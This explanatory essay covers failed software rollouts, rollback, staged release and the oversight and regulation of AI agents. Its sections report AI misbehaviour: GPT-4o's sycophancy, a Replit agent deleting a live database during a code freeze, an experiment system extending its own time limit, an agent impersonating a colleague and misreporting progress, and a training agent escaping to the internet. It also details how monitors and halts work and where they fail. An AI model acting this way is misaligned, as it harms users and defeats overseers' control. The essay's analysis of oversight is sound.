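Knight still had almost an hour and a half of warning on the day. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The wording would have meant little to most people, but someone who knew SMARS might well have asked why a function retired nine years earlier was producing errors.

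When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth began trading without limit. Senior staff saw a large position building but could not quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

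The technicians reasonably suspected the new code, since it had just gone into use. But Knight had changed both the code on the servers and the meaning of the flag, and the rollback reversed only the code. Disconnecting SMARS would have required no diagnosis. Some customers' orders would have had to wait, but each minute of trading cost Knight about $10 million on average.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

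### One input too few

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new program code in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it released "Rapid Response Content", files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for, without staging. It classed these files as configuration data, not code.

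In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, because the program then never looked up the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests all used a wildcard there, and so did the first files it released, in March and April.

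On 19 July a new file required a specific match in the 21st field. No 21st value existed, so the program read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike checked files before release with a separate program, the Content Validator. But the validator also assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it passed the file. The company also relied on a stress test from March and on several trouble-free releases. These were good evidence about files with a wildcard in the last field, but not about a file without one.

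CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. That is an average of more than 100,000 devices a minute. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800, hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted some emergency call centres.

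Computers that came online after 05:27 were safe, but any that already had the file would crash, restart, load the file again and crash again. Falcon loads early in startup to catch malicious programs that start then, so many machines crashed before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, because a wired computer gets online considerably faster and is more likely to download the correction before it crashes.

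If that failed, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, find the file and delete it. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that IT staff might not be able to do this remotely while Windows kept crashing. Computers with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key. About 97 per cent of Falcon installations were online again by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The number varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so 99 per cent is roughly the normal level.

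If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of these computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been a serious incident, but the company would almost certainly have noticed it.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, stopped the program from reading past the end of the list, and begun testing every new file before release. It also releases the files in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told Congress, "We are now treating the content updates as code" (quoted in CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*). The company was still releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day in September 2024, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024), so staging evidently did not prevent frequent updates.

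### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the AI model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

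OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the new signal probably made the model more agreeable. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, much as with Waymo's August 2025 release. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

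The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers relied on the favourable numbers instead and released the update. OpenAI now calls that decision "the wrong call".

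In OpenAI's defence, the testers' warning was vague. Those with concerns mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. A company that blocked every update some tester found slightly off would also block many good ones. But OpenAI could have waited a few days, asked the testers for examples and written a test for whatever they found. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy, so sycophancy was an obvious thing to test for.

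The A/B test worked like the first stage of a staged rollout, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Running the test with more users or for longer would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, as an interim fix that needed no retraining, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

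OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems such as deception and poor personality, based on testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Blocking launches on testers' judgement matters most, since new tests only cover problems that someone has already thought of. Commercial pressure could also erode this promise most easily, because keeping it means giving up a popular update on the basis of an impression.

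### Cloudflare's outages

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a routine query to return duplicate entries. The query built a file for software that identifies bots, and the duplicates pushed the file past a built-in limit of 200 entries. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its systems sent the file to every machine in the network, where it caused the software that handles traffic to fail.

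The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first some of the new files were good, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the problem within three minutes, but Cloudflare took about three hours to send out a correct file.

On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change that let its firewall examine larger requests. The change was meant to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. They used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, on a type of rule it had never disabled before. This triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. For 25 minutes, websites that accounted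 for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors, according to Cloudflare (2025).

Gradual release would probably have contained both failures. After November Cloudflare had started extending it to configuration changes, but it had not finished.

That work caused an outage too. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare automated the risky manual task of removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to announce. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the automated task was supposed to request a list of the addresses awaiting deletion. Its request left one setting blank, so it received a list of all the customers' addresses and started deleting them. Because it worked through the list gradually, it had withdrawn only 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

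### Staged rollout and health checks

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes the staged rollout that the company already used for new software. Before a release, the team decides which measurements will show success or failure, how quickly to widen the release, and what to do if it fails. The software goes first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to customers on free plans, then to a growing share of everyone else. If a measurement gets worse at any stage, the system automatically returns to the previous version.

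These health checks need enough traffic to separate a real fault from chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 normally fails and that failures are independent. A first stage that handles 100,000 requests will have about 100 failures, give or take 10. If an update doubles the failure rate, the count rises to about 200 and the check catches it easily. If it raises the rate by a tenth, the count rises to about 110, which could be chance. Over 10 million requests, the same increase raises the count from about 10,000, give or take 100, to about 11,000, which is clearly a real fault. Engineers therefore hold a release at each stage, and they have to wait longer to detect smaller faults.

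The check must also measure the kind of failure the update could cause. Crashes are easy to count, but flattery probably registered as success in OpenAI's A/B test. A check for sycophancy would have detected it.

Cloudflare finished its programme by May 2026 and now releases most configuration changes in stages. If a program cannot read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, the program is set to let traffic through with reduced checking wherever that is better than an outage. These fallbacks work even when a bad file gets past the first stage. Microsoft likewise requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

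### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores old software, but it doesn't necessarily reverse what the new software did.

| Incident | Time to stop the fault | Time to undo its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Never; Knight bore the loss |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days for about 99% of installations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 5 days | Unknown |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours | Over 5½ hours |
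| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | 50 minutes | About 5 hours |

Restoring the old setting fully fixed only the December outage, because the servers had lost nothing and could still receive it. In February, the task had deleted some customers' settings as well as their addresses, and Cloudflare had to rebuild those settings on every machine. OpenAI could restore the old model, but users had already received the new model's advice.

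Crashed computers need a repair method that does not depend on the broken software. Microsoft has added "quick machine recovery" to Windows. If a computer cannot start, this feature connects it to the internet from a separate recovery system and looks for a fix. *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages* (Miller, 2025) notes that the feature works only once Microsoft has published a fix, and that it does not roll the computer back. In July 2026 Microsoft made a separate rollback feature generally available for Windows 11, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Point-in-Time Restore for Windows 11* (2026). Microsoft is also helping security companies move their products out of the kernel, so that a fault is less likely to bring down the whole computer.

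### Order limits and trading halts

A limit stops a machine when some total gets too high, whatever the cause, so it suits machines that act faster than people can diagnose a fault, such as trading programs and AI agents. Since 2011, an SEC rule has required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under this rule (SEC, 2013).

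Knight had parts of such a system. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk monitor relied on a person watching a screen. The screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they grew steadily, they increased by about $148 million a minute and passed $2 million in about a second. Even a much looser automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

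A more precise control would compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the firm had already bought 1,000, the control would block further purchases. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Knight could have found the gap in its controls earlier. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

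Exchanges can also halt trading. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, unless the session is nearly over. This would hardly have helped Knight, because the firm bought and sold similar amounts and did not push the whole market in one direction. Halts in single stocks would have suited the case better, because in 37 stocks Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. But such a halt begins only after the price has moved, so it protects other investors better than it protects the firm with the fault.

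Limits are hard to set because one that is too low stops legitimate business on a busy day, and staff may learn to override it. Cloudflare plans a similar "circuit breaker" for changes that spread too fast or too widely. In the February outage, the task withdrew about 22 blocks of addresses a minute on average, so a breaker set at 50 blocks would have stopped it in a little over two minutes instead of 50 minutes. That limit would be too low if large customers often withdraw hundreds of blocks at once, which Cloudflare can check in its records.

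### Fast release or careful testing

When an update corrects a known fault, staging it is worth the delay if:

harm per hour from the known fault × hours of delay < chance that the update is bad × harm that staging would prevent

Suppose attackers are breaking into 100 unprotected computers an hour, and staging a security update delays it by four hours, allowing 400 more break-ins. Suppose also that one update in 10,000 crashes every computer that receives it, which would mean one such update every two and a half years at CrowdStrike's pace of about 11 a day. All these figures except the pace are invented. An update sent to 8.5 million computers at once would then cause 850 crashes on average, while one sent to 1 per cent first would cause about nine. Staging would therefore prevent about 840 crashes but allow 400 more break-ins.

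If a break-in does three times as much damage as a crash, sending the update to everyone at once is better than a slower staged release, but a 20-minute first stage is better still. Computers that crash on loading a file do so within minutes, so this stage would catch the fault, and it would allow only about 33 more break-ins. It would be worthwhile even if a break-in were 20 times as bad as a crash. A short first stage is therefore a sensible minimum for urgent patches, though it would not catch a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI took days to recognise.

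The argument for speed is also weaker in these cases than it first appears. CrowdStrike's file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm. Knight was preparing for the first day of a new service, which it could have joined later. Cloudflare had an emergency in December, but it released the urgent change gradually. The change that caused the outage could have waited, because it switched off an internal tool that did not affect customers.

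A temporary workaround also makes the speed of a patch less important. Cloudflare argues that the architecture around a security flaw matters more than how fast the flaw is patched. Cloudflare sells that kind of protection, so it has an interest in the argument, but the Patriot case supports it, because regular restarts could have substituted for the patch.

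## AI agents that act faster than their users can check

In July 2025 an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company's live database during a publicised trial. The user had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) says that the agent could not undo the deletion. But Replit's platform had kept a snapshot, a saved copy of the data, and the database was restored from it. Replit's chief executive said such a deletion "should never be possible".

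Replit separated live data from test data, so the same mistaken command would delete only test data. The company also improved its rollback and added a planning mode in which the agent cannot act. None of these repairs depended on the agent following instructions better.

A model usually obeys an instruction not to do something, but withholding the permission it needs stops it every time. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, gives another example. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When some experiments ran too long, the system tried to extend the limit instead of shortening them.

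### Approving every step

An AI agent combines a language model with software that carries out what the model writes. The user states a goal and the model turns it into a plan. The agent then runs commands, edits files and operates other programs, and the model uses each result to choose the next action. Passi and Singh point out that the user hands over discretion as well as work, since the model's output determines how the agent pursues the goal. A user who asks for "clean" data, for instance, may not learn which measurements the agent threw away.

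Requiring a person to approve each action before the agent takes it is too slow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about 270 an hour. If a person needed 30 seconds to understand each one, an hour of the agent's work would take more than two hours to check. The agent would spend most of its time waiting, and the user might as well do some of the tasks by hand.

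Many users keep approving an agent's actions but stop reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue". Users are trying to finish a job while supervising the agent, and every careful check delays the job. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Automation bias makes both shortcuts more tempting. Much of this evidence comes from small studies and developers' own accounts, so it is better evidence that approval fatigue exists than of how common it is.

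Careless approvals may also affect later versions of the agent, because developers can train models on people's responses. If users approve actions they haven't read, training could reinforce actions that nobody checked.

Agents that ask for permission less often should be easier to oversee, because a user who sees three requests an hour can think about each one. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the agent would request permission only before "actions of consequence". But the software then has to identify which actions are consequential, and if it misses one, the user is never asked. Remote assistance for driverless cars has the same problem when the car has to recognize that it needs help.

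### A second model as the reviewer

A second AI model can review actions as fast as the agent takes them, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in human reviewers. OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, which sends potentially dangerous operations back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

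As with Waymo's Critic, the reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent if both learned from similar data. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability:

share of tasks with an undetected error = (agent's error rate × reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when both models do worse on the same tasks. In an invented example, the agent gets 10 per cent of tasks wrong and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. If their failures were unrelated, 1 per cent of tasks would end with an undetected error. But suppose a fifth of the tasks are hard, and each model fails on 40 per cent of the hard tasks and 2.5 per cent of the easy ones. Each still fails 10 per cent of the time on average, but about 3.3 per cent of tasks now end with an undetected error.

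Even so, the reviewer in this example catches two-thirds of the errors. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Conventional tools that test for a specific fault, such as a memory error, are more independent of the agent because they don't learn from the same data, but they can't check whether the user wanted the database deleted.

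### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary tasks such as running an analysis or drawing a plot. The researchers run each task under fixed conditions and examine the results and logs afterwards, without watching the agents work. Some agents appeared to have completed a task, but on closer review had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Someone who looked only at the finished plot could easily have accepted it.

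This is auditing, which comes too late to prevent mistakes the agent has already made. Live monitoring can catch a mistake in time if the user can follow what is happening. Steering means setting the task, constraints and permissions before the work starts. Passi and Singh argue that users need auditing, monitoring and steering, and that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The people in this laboratory evaluate agents professionally, so ordinary users probably find overseeing them even harder.

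Wang and colleagues' data suggest that monitoring is hard. They analysed 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

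So a good monitor would often have had something to find, but a person watching live would have had to pick it out from a long record in which most steps looked fine. The figures are uncertain because an AI model did the annotation and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered.

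### Setting limits in advance

Ghanem proposes that a named person decide in advance which kinds of action the agent may take at full speed, and within what bounds. These should be actions the organisation can undo quickly enough to tolerate a mistake. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it is too urgent to wait, the agent can't take it.

Ghanem writes about computer security, where an agent may have to respond to an attack within seconds:

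| Action | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Sort and merge security alerts | Act, with people informed afterwards |
| Block a source of suspicious traffic | Act at once, if the block expires by itself |
| Disconnect a live computer | Act at once, if someone has tested automatic restoration; otherwise wait for approval |
| Change the code that controls logins | Wait for approval |
| Change the limits themselves | Nothing; a person decides |

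The human is on the loop for the second row and in the loop for the fourth. For approvals, Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which should reduce automation bias. He also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrules a machine that makes errors isn't properly checking its recommendations.

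This arrangement saves human attention for the few decisions that need it. In the Replit case, the agent could delete test data at full speed but would need a person's approval to delete live data.

People still have to check some of the fast actions afterwards. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking someone to approve every action, but this may be too optimistic. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 20 are wrong, a bored approver who catches 10% of the errors still catches two. An auditor who carefully examines a sample of 100 actions and catches 90% of the errors in it will find about one, because the sample will contain only about one of the 20.

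The audit works better when the same error recurs. It has about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20 wrong actions each day, and if they share a cause, correcting that cause prevents the rest. But the audit doesn't prevent the errors it samples, so its value depends on whether they can be undone.

### What can be undone

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion, writing that it "converts an error into a cost." It is also the hardest to judge, because it depends on more than the command. Deleting a database is reversible if somebody has kept a copy, but any data added since the copy was made is lost. If a shop takes 50 orders an hour and backs up its database at midnight, a deletion at 6 p.m. loses 900 orders even if the restoration works perfectly.

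Copies also expire. An undo works only if:

time to notice + time to restore < time for which the undo remains available

A company that keeps backups for a week can recover from a deletion, because somebody will notice it within minutes. It may not recover if an agent miscalculates a few entries in the accounts each day and nobody checks the accounts until the end of the month.

Some of an agent's actions have effects outside any system that the user can restore. The agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to its earlier state would leave the account renamed and the message sent. A person could change the account name back, but nobody can make the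 recipient forget a message they have read, which matters much more if it contains a customer's medical records.

Wang and colleagues note that restoring an agent with current tools can cause new harm, because the agent may repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment. Ordinary software can prevent this by attaching a unique key to each payment so that the bank ignores a duplicate. This safeguard may fail for a restored agent because its model writes the request again, and the new version may not match the old key.

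Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Rollback is therefore less useful here than it was with the A320, where the old software did not have the suspected fault. Someone also has to understand what went wrong and correct the agent's plan or instructions, which a quick undo was supposed to avoid.

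Small reversible actions can also add up to a large irreversible loss. If an agent wrongly blocks one customer for an hour, the shop can unblock the account and apologise. If it blocks 100,000 customers on the busiest day of the year, many will have bought elsewhere before the shop unblocks them. Ghanem's example of blocking traffic therefore includes a rate limit as well as an expiry time. Like the order limits that might have saved Knight Capital, a cap on the total limits the loss even if whoever set it misjudged the individual action.

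Ghanem's formal rule is looser than his description of it, because it lets an agent take an urgent, irreversible action if an independent check has verified it. That may be reasonable when a proof or a reliable test covers everything that could go wrong, but few checks do, and a missed error does the most harm when the action is urgent and irreversible. A stricter version would let the agent act at speed only on listed actions that somebody has reversed in a drill, and would make all other actions wait. This would slow agents down, especially in the first months, while the list is short.

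Ghanem says that his article reports no experiment, and he leaves each organisation to decide how much reversibility is enough. He also limits the proposal to software security, because machines that act on the physical world often can't undo their actions, as when a robotaxi collides with something.

### OpenAI's pause and its 35-second halt

On 20 September 2026 an agent that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

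The monitoring worked fairly well, since a person knew of the problem within about 15 minutes. Nearly all the delay came afterwards. This was OpenAI's second such incident in three months. In July, several of its models got past their controls during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added network blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞. It also gave up training that model. The pause was a broad operating restriction, like Waymo's freeway halt in May, but it was easier to justify because it delayed research and presumably affected customers little.

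In November, OpenAI set out its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access. It gives three reasons for restricting research so tightly: the models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run very large teams of agents, and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

A separate account, OpenAI's *Control Room*, describes a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

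1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the permission check uses a temporarily stored answer, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

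If someone had ordered such a halt as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about 162. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would barely shorten that time. Detecting the problem sooner would help much more, since the alert alone took 12 minutes.

How much AI agents can do in 35 seconds depends on the task and on how many agents are running. The agent that renamed its account worked at a pace of two or three actions every 35 seconds. OpenAI has used a team of 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem, and at the same pace a team that size would take about 26,000 actions in that time.

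The number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to the damage, though. Knight Capital's loss grew by about $10 million a minute, so a halt after 35 seconds would have limited it to roughly $6 million. But an agent can delete a database with a single command, and a halt one second later is too late. Only permissions and backups set up beforehand can protect against that kind of harm.

Control Room also seems to stop only the model. If an agent has already started a program that deletes files, refusing the agent's next request would not by itself end that program. An abrupt halt could also leave work half done, with some files moved and others not. Whoever stops an agent may therefore still have to stop the programs it started and repair any unfinished changes.

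If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers. This default works well for research, where stopping a job usually only causes a delay, but it would be a bad choice for a driverless car in traffic. Cloudflare chose the opposite default for some of its software.

The system covers research at OpenAI, and the company handles its public services separately. Before release, staff also use new models outside the closed research environment, with access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. For those uses, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. A central halt also requires the company to control the computers that run the model. Stan cites experts who doubt that a single switch is enough, because large models run in many data centres and their developer may not control all of them. A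 developer that has released a model for anyone to download has no central point at which to refuse requests.

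## What the law requires of updates and of human overseers

Developers adopted most of the safeguards described so far voluntarily. Where the law requires a safeguard, countries and industries differ mainly in when the duty begins.

| Rules | What a maker needs before sending out an update |
|---|---|
| US vehicle law | Nothing; duties begin when the maker finds a safety defect |
| UN Regulation 156 | A certified process for managing updates, and a fresh approval if the update affects what the authority approved |
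| China's 2025 notice | A filing with the authorities |
| US medical device law | Approval of any significant change, unless an approved plan already covers it |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A new assessment if the change is substantial |

### Recalls in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no regulator checks software updates before release. Waymo did not need permission for the August 2025 release that made some of its cars pass school buses, or for the hotfix that followed.

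Once a maker determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal standard, it has five working days to send NHTSA a defect report describing the fault, the vehicles and the planned remedy. It must also tell owners and dealers and fix the fault for free, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*. The maker must send owners a letter by first-class mail even if an over-the-air update has already fixed their cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over-the-air recalls carry legal risks for auto manufacturers*.

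In an article for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith defends using the word "recall" for software fixes but distinguishes "virtual recalls" from "physical recalls". He notes that many over-the-air updates are not recalls because they have nothing to do with safety.

The paperwork matters because it creates a public record that remains after the fault is fixed. In its letter to Waymo about the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asks for eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. A maker that sends out a safety fix without declaring a defect avoids both the reports and the public record. The maker is also the first to judge whether a fault counts as a defect, so the system depends heavily on the maker's honesty.

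Software has made it much faster to get a recall remedy ready. NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) shows that makers had a final remedy within 60 days in 79 per cent of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025. But those recalls covered only 53 per cent of the recalled vehicles, so the slower recalls tended to be the larger ones. Building up a stock of spare parts often delays a large recall, and an over-the-air update doesn't need one.

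If incidents continue after the remedy, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works and covers the right vehicles. It can demand data from the maker, press for a second recall, and go to court if the maker refuses. The government tests a patch only at this stage, which comes late. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school bus patch in November 2026, 11 months after the December 2025 recall, and its 2024 query into Tesla's Autopilot patch appears to have no published conclusion.

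### A certified process for updates

UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and some other countries apply, has been in force since January 2021. It requires a carmaker to have a software update management system, a documented process for preparing, testing and delivering updates. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, audits this process and issues a certificate valid for at most three years, according to its *Software updates*.

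UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the maker to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. The maker must also work out whether the update changes anything the authority approved when it allowed the vehicle onto the market, for example because the old test results no longer apply. If so, the maker must return to the authority before sending out the update.

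The maker must tell owners what an update is for, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable during installation. If installing the update while the car is being driven might be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until installation finishes. If installation fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

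That last rule covers only updates that fail to install, so it would not have applied to the school bus regression, which installed correctly. Regulation 156 as a whole would probably not have stopped that regression either, because the maker does the testing and the authority mostly checks that a testing process exists. The regulation would have been more useful against Knight Capital's incomplete installation.

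An inspector must also be able to read the software's version or identification number through a standard port on the vehicle, which could help investigators. Airbus had no complete live record when it had to find its A320s with suspect software, and Tesla withholds the software version from some of its public crash reports.

### The UN regulation on driverless cars

Regulation 156 governs how a car's software is updated, but not how well the car drives. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation on automated driving. It requires a safety management system and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk), according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

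UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the UN regulation on driverless vehicles the first global regulation of its kind, but it is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

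The forum also prepared a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It calls for simulated, track and road tests, and for monitoring and reporting after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). But it takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, as Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes, so it doesn't apply to Waymo or Tesla in the United States until NHTSA adopts rules based on it.

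Monitoring after release may turn out to be the most useful part. A safety case argues that a particular version of the software is safe, so a company that retrains its driving model every few weeks has to keep showing that the argument holds.

### China's filing rule

In February 2025 China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on cars with driver assistance and over-the-air updates. The notice took effect immediately, according to TÜV Rheinland's *China*. Carmakers must submit technical details of both features when they apply to sell a model, Just Auto reports, and must file updates with the authorities.

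The number of recalls explains these rules better than the crash people often link them to. According to China Daily, makers recalled 2.56 million vehicles in China in 2024 over problems with driver assistance, 23 per cent of all vehicles recalled that year. The crash happened on 29 March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance hit a barrier on a highway in Anhui province, killing three people. By Xiaomi's account, only a few seconds passed between the car's warning and the impact. The notice came out a month before the crash, so the crash can't have caused it.

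The crash probably did affect how strictly officials applied the notice. Within weeks the ministry called carmakers to a meeting and told them to test driver assistance fully, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating in advertisements (summarized in SMM's *MIIT*). The advertising rule matters for supervision because a driver who believes the car drives itself has little reason to watch the road.

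The market regulator went further in a draft published that August, which would bar companies from sending out an update without filing it first, releasing a version without thorough testing, or using an update to conceal a defect, according to Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. The ban on concealment addresses the gap in American law, where a regulator may never hear of an unannounced fix. If companies must file every update, officials can at least search the filings for fixes that should have been recalls.

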